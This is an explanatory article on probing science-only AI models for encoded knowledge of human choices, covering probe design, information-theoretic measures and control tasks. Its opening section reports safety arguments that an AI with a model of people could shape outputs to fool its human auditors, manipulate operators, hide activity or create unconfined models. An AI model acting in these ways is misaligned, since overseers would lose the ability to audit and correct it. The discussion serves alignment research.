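# Probing science-only models for latent predictions of human behavior

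## What it would mean for a science-only model to encode human psychology

A science-only model is an AI model trained only on scientific or mathematical data, with material about people left out or kept to a minimum. Some AI safety researchers favor such models because a system that has learned little about people should have difficulty deceiving or manipulating them. One way to test whether a particular model has learned little about people is to train a probe, a small supervised model that tries to predict some fact about human behavior from the numbers the larger model computes internally. The result is hard to interpret, partly because the probe itself learns from examples of human behavior and partly because "encoding human psychology" can mean several things.

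### The case for leaving people out

Much research on safe AI, by contrast, tries to have systems learn human values from what people say, choose or approve of, because those values are hard to write down. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call what a system learns this way about human preferences, thinking or behavior "human models", and argue for caution. Their argument starts from the point that a model of human approval captures what looks good to people with limited time and information, which can differ from what they want on reflection.

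Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its builders first run it in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, on made-up city data. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favor. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good, since nothing in the system selected for appeal. If it does have such a model, the optimization that improves a design can also make it more appealing, and reviewers have no independent way to notice when a design is more appealing than it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that modeling people makes the audit less independent because it raises the mutual information (how much can be learned about one quantity from another) between the system's outputs and the human judgment used to audit them. They compare the problem to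 a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that the score becomes a worse measure of the student's knowledge as it rises.

Leaving out human models does not entirely remove the problem. When reviewers reject odd designs and debug the system until the oddities stop, they also select for designs that get past reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between rounds of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can optimize for the reviewers' approval throughout its work.

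They also worry about manipulation. In their view, a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them, so an ordinary bug is more dangerous in such a system. A good psychological model makes it easier to break into secure computers, hide activity and mislead operators, because a system can use it to infer what mistakes people tend to make and which loopholes they overlook.

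The main counterargument is that a system without human models is harder for people to oversee. Feedback on how a system reasons, rather than on whether its answers are right, reveals a lot about the people who give it. Developers who want to keep a system from modeling people therefore have to give up much of that feedback, and may lose more safety than they gain.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training scheme called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals with transparency tools to make sure that it "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox". The inspection matters a lot because Hubinger does not expect the choice of data to be enough. He thinks that the best possible solvers of STEM problems would probably have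 goals that conflict with people's, and that a model confined to its sandbox could still create other models that are not confined. Unlike the other ten proposals, STEM AI could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not modeling people at all.

Data restricted to science may still contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that tasks that seem independent of humans leak some information about the human motives behind them. A transit network serves human passengers, so it is hard to specify the problem of designing one without modeling them. Less obviously, abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them, especially if the designers tuned them to stand in for problems that matter to people.

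Developers already use milder versions of this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering training data an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes one of the larger experiments, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Filtering could remove knowledge that served as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. Human psychology is probably harder to filter out. A filter can look for virology papers, but traces of human behavior may lie in how often a number occurs or in which problems somebody thought worth posing.

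### Activations, probes and scores

Researchers who want to find out what a chatbot has learned about people can start by asking it questions. A model that only completes equations, or whose only input is brain scans, can't process the questions or answer them, so researchers have to look at its internal computations instead.

Take a model trained on nothing but arithmetic, and two gambles. Gamble A pays $50 for certain. Gamble B pays $110 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

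EV = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and xᵢ is its payoff. The expected value is $50 for A and $55 for B, so someone who always maximizes expected value takes B. Real people depart from this rule systematically, and many would prefer the certain $50. The example follows *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), in which Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a small language model on equations such as 0.5*100=+50 and then tried to predict human choices from its internals. The model receives only the arithmetic involved in the gambles, and the probe alone has to predict which gamble people prefer.

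As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The list from one layer is also called an embedding, and in the arithmetic model it has 320 entries. To build a probe, researchers keep the model's weights fixed, run the model on many inputs, and record the activations for each input with a label, which in the gamble example is the share of people who chose B. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.

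A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the activations. Barez and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and ŷ is the prediction. The probe learns the weights W and the constant b from the labels. The function g converts the sum into the right kind of output. It leaves the sum alone when the target is an ordinary quantity, and turns it into probabilities when the target is a category. For the gambles, g can be the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output is a predicted share of people choosing B. This is logistic regression, the method that Zhu and colleagues used. As inputs they took the model's embeddings for the expected value of each gamble and for the difference between the two. Their largest set of labels came from an experiment with 13,006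 choice problems.

A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own, which can compute new combinations of the activations before the final weighted sum:

ŷ = g(W₂ σ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂)

Here σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer holds B's probability and B's payoff as two separate numbers. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, so it cannot recover the expected value, which is their product. A nonlinear probe can approximate that product.

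A probe's score on its training examples means little, because a linear probe with 320 weights and a constant can fit almost any 321 labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers therefore train the probe on some examples and score it on others, called held-out data. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into ten parts and train ten probes, testing each on a different part and training it on the other nine. A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations on held-out data, which is also roughly how *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the word.

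Accuracy, one of three scores that recur in this literature, is the share of held-out cases that the probe gets right. It suits a yes-or-no target, such as whether most people chose B. It needs a comparison with guessing, because if the majority chose B in 70% of the problems, a probe that always predicts B is 70% accurate.

For a numerical target, such as the exact share of people who chose B, the usual score is R², the proportion of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

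R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

In this formula, y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average of the true values. A predictor scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it always predicts the average, and below 0 if it does worse than that.

Pearson's r measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores errors of level and scale, which R² penalizes. Suppose the true shares for three problems are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a probe predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The predictions fall on a rising straight line when plotted against the true shares, so r and r² are both exactly 1. But every prediction is far too low, and the formula above gives an R² of about −8.6.

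Papers often report the square of r as R², so it helps to check which quantity a table contains. Zhu and colleagues report adjusted R² for their logistic regressions and squared r for the other models in the comparison. Adjusted R² lowers the score to account for the number of inputs, but this adjustment is not a test on held-out data. The researchers ran ten-fold cross-validation separately, as a robustness check.

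### Four things "encode" can mean

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean when they call an internal state a representation. They separate four aspects: a state can carry information, the information can be useful for the system's goals, it can be in a usable format, and the system can actually use it. For a science-only model, usefulness matters less, and the training data need to be considered separately. Someone who says "this model encodes human psychology" might therefore be making any of four claims.

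The weakest claim is that the training data contain information about human psychology. Zhu and colleagues generated some of their equations to match real-world frequencies, drawing probabilities from a distribution fitted to English phrases for likelihood and amounts from one fitted to debits from British bank accounts. The numbers therefore reflect how people talk and spend, even though the equations don't mention people. Kumar and Garrabrant had this kind of leak in mind. However, this claim is only about the dataset, and a model could train on such equations without learning the pattern.

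A second claim is that the activations contain the information. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognizing the intent of drones, formally defines a representation as encoding a quantity if the mutual information between them exceeds some positive threshold, whether or not any particular readout can recover it. This standard is very easy to meet. If a layer preserves the probabilities and payoffs of the two gambles, it contains everything about people's choices that the gambles determine, as does a written description of the gambles. Training cannot increase this information further, because once the weights are fixed the activations are a function of the input, and no function of the input carries more information about people's choices than the input does.

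Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, although the brain has to process them much further to make that identity explicit. An encrypted file likewise holds its original contents, but only someone with the key can recover them. Containing information in this sense is no evidence that a model has learned anything about people.

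A more demanding claim is that training made the information easy to extract. How easy it is depends on what does the extracting, as the encrypted file shows. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines decodability as a property of a representation together with a family of readouts and a tolerance for error. The same activations may be decodable by nonlinear probes but not by linear ones. Neuroscientists often use linear decodability as their standard, reasoning that a later stage of the brain could plausibly compute one weighted sum. Likewise, if a weighted sum of a network's activations predicts people's choices well, a later layer could plausibly compute that prediction in one short step. The claim about training also requires that human choices be easier to predict from the trained model than from something that lacks the training.

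Even then, it matters which part of human behavior the probe predicts. People's choices partly follow expected value. A probe could therefore predict them fairly well from a model that computes the difference between a gamble's expected value of $55 and a certain $50, even if the model encodes nothing specific to humans. Predicting people's preference for the certain $50 would be stronger evidence that the model encodes human psychology, because arithmetic alone gives no reason for that preference.

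The last claim is that the model uses the information, so that it affects later computation. Easy extraction does not guarantee this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized what they saw. Language models, too, can encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. In the arithmetic model, a pattern in the activations that tracks human choices could be a by-product that has no effect on the next symbol of the equation. Probing cannot rule this out, because a probe reads the activations without changing them. Evidence of use has to come from interventions that remove or alter the information.

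Of the four, use comes closest to what Hubinger's transparency tools would have to rule out, and a system that manipulates people must be using what it has learned about them. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about bugs also covers accurate predictions of human choices that a network encodes but doesn't use, since a small change may be enough for the network to start using them. Probes can provide evidence of this unused knowledge. Barez and colleagues list audits for encoded sensitive information as an appropriate use of probing, but list claims about what a model uses and evaluations of whether it is safe as inappropriate uses.

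## The argument that the probe learns the mapping itself

A probe that predicts people's choices from a model's activations is trained using records of human choices as labels. The learned-mapping worry is that the probe succeeds because of what it learned from those labels rather than anything the model had learned.

Researchers who study language models first ran into this problem when they trained probes to recover grammatical facts, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They often took high accuracy as a sign that the model encodes grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the probe had "just learned the task" instead. They pointed out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

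### Four premises, tested on the gambles

For human behavior, the argument has four premises:

1. The probe's labels are records of human behavior.
2. The input partly determines that behavior.
3. The activations preserve the input.
4. A flexible enough probe, given enough labels, can learn any function of the input.

If all four hold, a probe can predict human behavior from a model that has learned nothing about people. A probe would also succeed on a model that had learned a lot of psychology, so success alone doesn't show whether the model learned anything about people. Scoring the probe on held-out gambles doesn't show this either. It tests whether the probe learned a general rule or memorized its examples, but the probe can learn a general rule from the labels too.

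The premise about labels is true of any supervised probe for behavior. In the largest dataset that Zhu and colleagues used, the labels summarize the choices of 15,153 people.

The premise about the input can be more or less true. Most people who prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $110 would probably switch if the $110 became $500, so the numbers in the gamble affect the choice. A small neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained directly on the features of the gambles explained 62.3% of the variance in held-out choice shares. The premise fails when the input is unrelated to the behavior. If each gamble came with a random string of digits and the model received only the digits, no probe, however flexible, could predict the choices on held-out data.

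A transformer's activations almost always preserve its input, even though several components of this design, which underlies most language models, can map different values to the same value. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict what comes next. Their proof considers the distance between the activations that any two different prompts produce at the last position. This distance depends so smoothly on the network's weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The researchers constructed weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights then fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it,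 so the result holds for both untrained and trained networks.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at every position of a layer, and it recovered 100 prompts from the language model GPT-2 Small without an error. Two prompts can have the same activations only if someone engineers the model that way, for instance by giving two words exactly the same starting numbers.

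The arithmetic model is a small decoder-only transformer, so the theorem probably applies to it. The expressions 0.5*110 and 0.55*100 both equal 55, but they should produce different activations, so a probe could in principle learn that people treat the two gambles differently. However, the theorem guarantees only that the activations differ, and the difference may be tiny. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart. A probe trained on few labels may not be able to use a difference that small.

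The premise about flexible probes holds in theory, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, although it may need an enormous number of hidden units. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found a practical case in models that predict the properties of molecules. Steier used linear regression to remove information about a molecule's composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions) from the activations. The probes then had to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone, so they should have failed. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, still reached an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 by rebuilding the missing signal from nonlinear traces left in the activations. Steier switched to linear probes, which cannot do this.

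Zhu and colleagues also used a linear method, logistic regression, which can't learn every function of the gamble. The full worry therefore doesn't apply to their result, but a weaker form does. Suppose the activations hold two separate numbers, the difference in expected value between the gambles and B's chance of paying out. Logistic regression trained on human labels will put weight on both and correctly predict that many people turn down the even chance of $110. The two numbers come from the arithmetic model, but the weight on the second, which expresses how much people dislike risk, comes from the labels.

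### Why a perfect probe measures the task

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave the argument a mathematical form and drew a more radical conclusion from it. Let T be the label, S the input and R the activations. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits. It is one bit if people are equally likely to choose A or B. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, and the mutual information is the difference:

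I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no function f of the input carries more information about the label than the input does:

I(T;f(S)) ≤ I(T;S)

The activations are one such function. If no two inputs share the same activations, the input is also a function of the activations, and the inequality holds in the other direction as well. The two quantities must then be equal:

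I(T;R) = I(T;S)

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences have the same activations, reasoning that an exact match is extremely unlikely. A later theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues supports this assumption for decoder-only models.

A probe gives an estimate of I(T;R). Its average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, splits into three parts:

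loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + the probe's own error

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on measuring what language models can do, credits this decomposition to Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz. The error is never negative, so the label's entropy minus the probe's loss cannot exceed the mutual information, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. They called Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy, because learning the task and finding the structure in the activations are the same in terms of information.

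With a perfect probe, the error is zero and the estimate equals I(T;S), which doesn't depend on the model. A perfect probe for the gambles would get the same score on the arithmetic model, an untrained copy of it and a commercial chatbot, provided that each preserves the gamble. That score would measure how far a gamble determines what people choose.

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for comparison. Hewitt and Liang had proposed control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. Pimentel and colleagues kept the labels and simplified the activations. A control function c takes the activations and discards part of what they contain, and the gain is the information lost as a result:

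G(T,R,c) = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

Their control functions discarded a word's context and kept only its identity. The word "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, so context should help a probe to label it. Without any input, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on the activations of BERT, a widely used language model, reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on a standard numerical code for the isolated word reduced it to 0.39. BERT's estimated gain is the difference, 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The BERT probe did better than the isolated-word probe in only five of the eleven languages tested.

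For the gambles, a control function could reduce the activations to the difference in expected value. The gain would then measure how much people's choices depend on other features of the gamble, such as whether one option is certain. With perfect probes, however, the gain would still be a fact about people, and it would be the same for every model that preserves the gamble.

Real probes are imperfect enough that the estimated gain in Turkish was −0.13 bits, although a true gain can't be negative. The probe on BERT's activations did worse than the probe on isolated words because it had too few examples to learn to extract everything the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that the same information can be easier to extract from one representation than from another, and called on others to define ease of extraction properly.

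### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion drawn from it. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain version, yet decrypting it is useful, and in their view a language model's processing of a sentence is useful in the same way. They argued that because mutual information doesn't measure this usefulness, estimating it is not the goal of probing. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on whether language models represent future outcomes, takes a similar position. It aims to find out how a model organizes and uses information that the input already contains.

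To measure the useful work, Hewitt and colleagues adopted a definition from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f receives the activations r and gives a probability to every possible label t. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

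H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach, and E is the average over all cases. Usable information is the improvement over the best member of the family that doesn't see the activations:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of noise, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the label. So the R² of a linear probe already estimates usable information.

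Under a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, explains that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

For example, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Let g be +1 if both gambles offer gains and −1 if both threaten losses, and let r be +1 if B is the riskier gamble and −1 if A is. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and everyone follows this pattern. People then choose B exactly when g × r = −1. Neither number helps predict the choice by itself, nor does a weighted sum of the two, so the best logistic regression on g and r gives B a probability of one half every time. That leaves the full one bit of uncertainty, so the usable information is 0 bits.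 If a layer of the model has computed the product g × r, logistic regression on that layer can predict every choice, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

The model has clearly done something useful here by multiplying, but the product would be equally useful for predicting the choices of imaginary people with the opposite tastes, who gamble with gains and play safe with losses. The probe would only have to reverse the sign of one weight, which it would learn to do from the labels. More usable information about human choices therefore shows that the model made them easier to predict, but not that it learned whether people prefer to gamble with gains or with losses.

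### Counting only what the activations add

The simplest way to allow for a baseline, such as expected value, is to train one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that this can hide a real contribution when the two contain different parts of the answer. Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline alone, and the other receives the baseline together with the activations. Writing Z for the baseline,

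I_V(R→T|Z) = H_V(T|Z) − H_V(T|Z,R)

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of choice problem:

| Gamble with the higher expected value | Riskier gamble | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 90% |
| B | B | 50% |
| A | A | 50% |
| A | B | 10% |

The baseline Z records which gamble has the higher expected value, while the activations R record only which is riskier. The permitted predictors are logistic regressions, which can match these percentages exactly.

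People choose B half the time overall, so the uncertainty is 1 bit without any input. With the baseline alone, the best prediction is 70% for B when B has the higher expected value and 30% when A does, which leaves 0.88 bits. The activations alone also leave 0.88 bits, for the same reason. Subtracting one score from the other therefore gives zero, as if the activations added nothing. With both inputs, the predictor gives the true percentages and the uncertainty falls to 0.73 bits. The activations therefore add 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits beyond the baseline, whereas they would have added nothing if they had only repeated the expected values.

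Conditional probing gave a different result in a case that Hewitt and Liang had not settled. ELMo, an older language model, has two layers that take context into account. Simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond what the isolated word provides, and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline occurred because the second layer had lost some of the information that the isolated word already provided.

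A conditional score still needs a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the data-processing inequality into one by estimating two reference points. The floor is the best R² that a stated set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best that the full input allows. Garg then calculates how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

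Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies into one estimate. To do that well, a model has to infer how much the studies' true results differ. When the data changed to make this harder to infer, the R² of a probe for the total weight the studies deserved fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after, so the input had become less informative and the model was doing about as well as before with what it had. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the contribution it measured fell by about half.

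For human choices, the floor could be how well expected value predicts them, and the ceiling could be how well the complete description of the gambles does. In the four-problem example, the floor is 0.12 bits and the ceiling is 0.27, and the activations recover the whole gap of 0.15 bits.

The result also depends on what goes into the baseline. In the example of gains and losses, the activations add 1 bit to a baseline of g and r, but nothing if the baseline also includes their product. A researcher who wants to separate psychology from arithmetic therefore has to include the relevant arithmetic in the baseline, and may not know in advance which arithmetic is relevant.

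### The answer depends on the family of probes

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately take no position on which family of predictors is correct. They treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, and recommend making that choice for reasons outside the experiment.

The choice of probe family can determine whether the model adds usable information. In the gains-and-losses example, the product of g and r gives logistic regression 1 bit of usable information. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product itself, so it gets the full bit from the raw input and the model adds nothing. If the family contains every function, no model can add anything to its input, as Pimentel and colleagues concluded. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes the opposite extreme, in which predictors that always give the same answer get no usable information from any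 input.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier argument by accounting for how many labels the probe has seen instead of restricting the probe. They pointed out that mutual information is the amount someone who already knew the true probabilities could extract, whereas a real probe has to learn them from a limited number of examples. Their measure is the information a probe can extract after seeing a given number of labels. It starts at zero and can become negative if the first few examples mislead the probe. With unlimited labels, it approaches mutual information if the probe is flexible enough to match the true probabilities, and usable information if it isn't.

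Pimentel and Cotterell gave each word a random list of numbers and trained probes to predict parts of speech from those lists. The probes learned slowly, but with enough English data they did almost as well as probes using a standard word representation learned from text. For the gambles, the same method would compare how many human choices a probe needs when it starts from the activations and when it starts from the raw numbers. If 100 labeled gambles were enough with the activations but 5,000 were needed with the raw numbers, using the activations would have greatly reduced what the probe had to learn. The comparison would still depend on the probe's design and starting assumptions, and the difference might disappear with all 13,006 problems available.

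## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn from its labels by training it on labels that no language model could have learned. Such a control task has the same inputs and the same kind of outputs as the real task, but arbitrary answers. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

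### Random tags for words

In Hewitt and Liang's main experiment, the real task was to label each word in a standard collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. To build the control task, they assigned a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary, drawing common tags more often so that the overall mix resembled the real one. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so if "dog" was assigned "adverb", every "dog" counted as an adverb.

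Each word's tag is fixed, so a probe that has learned the tag for "dog" in training can tag "dog" correctly in a held-out sentence. But the tags are assigned at random, so the tag for "dog" is no help in predicting the tag for "cat", and the probe has to memorize the words one by one. It can only guess at words that never occurred in training. The highest possible score is therefore the share of held-out words that also occurred in training, plus a few correct guesses on the rest.

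Hewitt and Liang trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations. They called the difference selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The activations came from the first context layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The results for four probes were, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
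|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe memorize far more of the random ones. The two designs would have looked equally good on real-tag accuracy alone.

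Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the score on the real task by 0.1 points and on the control task by 12.2. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, was then the most popular way to keep probes simple. It didn't help here, and it lowered the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Training on fewer sentences helped, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped, but only at some settings.

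A harder task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which compares two words' activations through a single grid of weights, was more selective (6.6) but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Selectivity alone isn't enough to choose between them, because the probe with a hidden layer may have found grammatical information that the bilinear probe couldn't.

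On the part-of-speech task, the more flexible hidden-layer probe often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe picked up signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combined them into a category that ELMo's representations did not encode.

Some of the linear probe's 26 points may come from general rules it learned from its labels, rather than from ELMo. For example, a probe can learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs. The control task only measures memorization, and its random tags contain no general rules, so a probe that relies on such rules can be highly selective. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong when a simple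 rule could predict the property well, which may be the case for gambles.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe on ELMo's second context layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% vs. 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can rely on it more. They left open which layer represents parts of speech better, and later work using conditional probing found the first slightly better.

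### Controls built around a suspected shortcut

ELMo is obsolete and these percentages are only of historical interest, but the method is still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies the original procedure, which assigns one random tag to each distinct word, to two Pythia models and extends it to numerical targets.

Other researchers have replaced the word with whatever they suspect the probe is exploiting. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the activations at one point in the written reasoning and inserted them into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the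 correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe learned to tell the two apart.

AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random recovering case higher than a random failed one, and guessing gives 0.5. Over 25 tasks, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B, two mid-sized open models. However, activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only an activation's position in the reasoning.

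Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this. In the first, all activations from the same position received the same random label, just as every "dog" received the same random tag. Selectivity, here a difference in AUROC, was 0.22 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. Each position kept its true success rate, but the labels no longer matched the individual cases, so a probe trained on them could learn only that early positions do better. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.55 on Llama, and selectivity was 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. Position therefore accounts for little of what the probes achieved. On a set of questions about causal judgment, however, Qwen's probe scored 0.52, slightly worse than the first control.

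The second control is the more useful model for human choices, because it keeps a known source of success and destroys the rest.

### Does the control measure only the probe?

Pimentel and colleagues rejected Hewitt and Liang's question and replaced control tasks with control functions, which simplify the activations. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the question in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, because the loss formula has separate terms for the mutual information and the probe's own error.

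They also argued that the two kinds of control are nearly equivalent if both use loss in place of accuracy. For the control task, they obtained

control loss − real loss = I(T;R) + (control error − real error) + constant

where I(T;R) is again the mutual information and each error is the probe's own error on that task. The difference in loss is a good guide to the mutual information if the probe falls equally far short on both tasks. Control functions lead to an expression of almost the same form. In both cases, nobody can compute the errors, because that would require knowing the true probabilities.

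To test the equivalence, Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish, and ranked the settings by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity and the control-function score was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because correlations were about as low when they switched between accuracy and loss within a single method. A more cautious conclusion is that none of these criteria can reliably replace another.

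Their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the activations. This isn't true when each word has one fixed tag, because the activations identify the word and the word determines the tag. A probe's score on random tags therefore depends partly on how easily it can recognize words from those activations.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this problem. They replaced the usual probe with a learned prefix, a series of vectors placed in front of the input and trained so that GPT-2 itself produces the right tag as its next output. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. They compared the prefix with two ordinary probes, and also ran all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The accuracies, in percent, were:

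| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random-weight GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

The prefix ranked worst of the three methods on selectivity because it learned more of the random tags than the other two. But it ranked best on the random-weight test, because it scored barely above the 12.6% that comes from always giving the most common tag.

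To find out why, Li and colleagues trained the three methods on random tags using the random-weight network. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed the same. Instead, it fell for all three methods, with the largest drop for the prefix, from 74.5% to 7.7%. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

This doesn't prove that the random-weight test gave the right ranking. A prefix works by steering the network's own computations, so a trained GPT-2 can help it memorize random tags, while a random-weight GPT-2 has little for it to steer. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Comparing selectivity is therefore safer between probes on the same activations than between models.

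A different objection is that some experiments don't need a control task. The probes in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and reach over 80% accuracy at most layers. The training and test sets share no words or word fragments, so a probe that had only memorized words would fail. The paper argues that this removes the concern behind control tasks. It adds that a language model receives words as arbitrary code numbers that don't reveal spelling, so the information about letters has to come from the activations.

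The first part of this defense applies to gambles too, since a probe that had only memorized the training gambles would fail on new ones. The second part doesn't, because the input includes a gamble's probabilities and payoffs.

### Shuffled choices

No control task for human choices is as well established as Hewitt and Liang's is for words. The following is an inference from the methods above, not the result of a published experiment on gambles.

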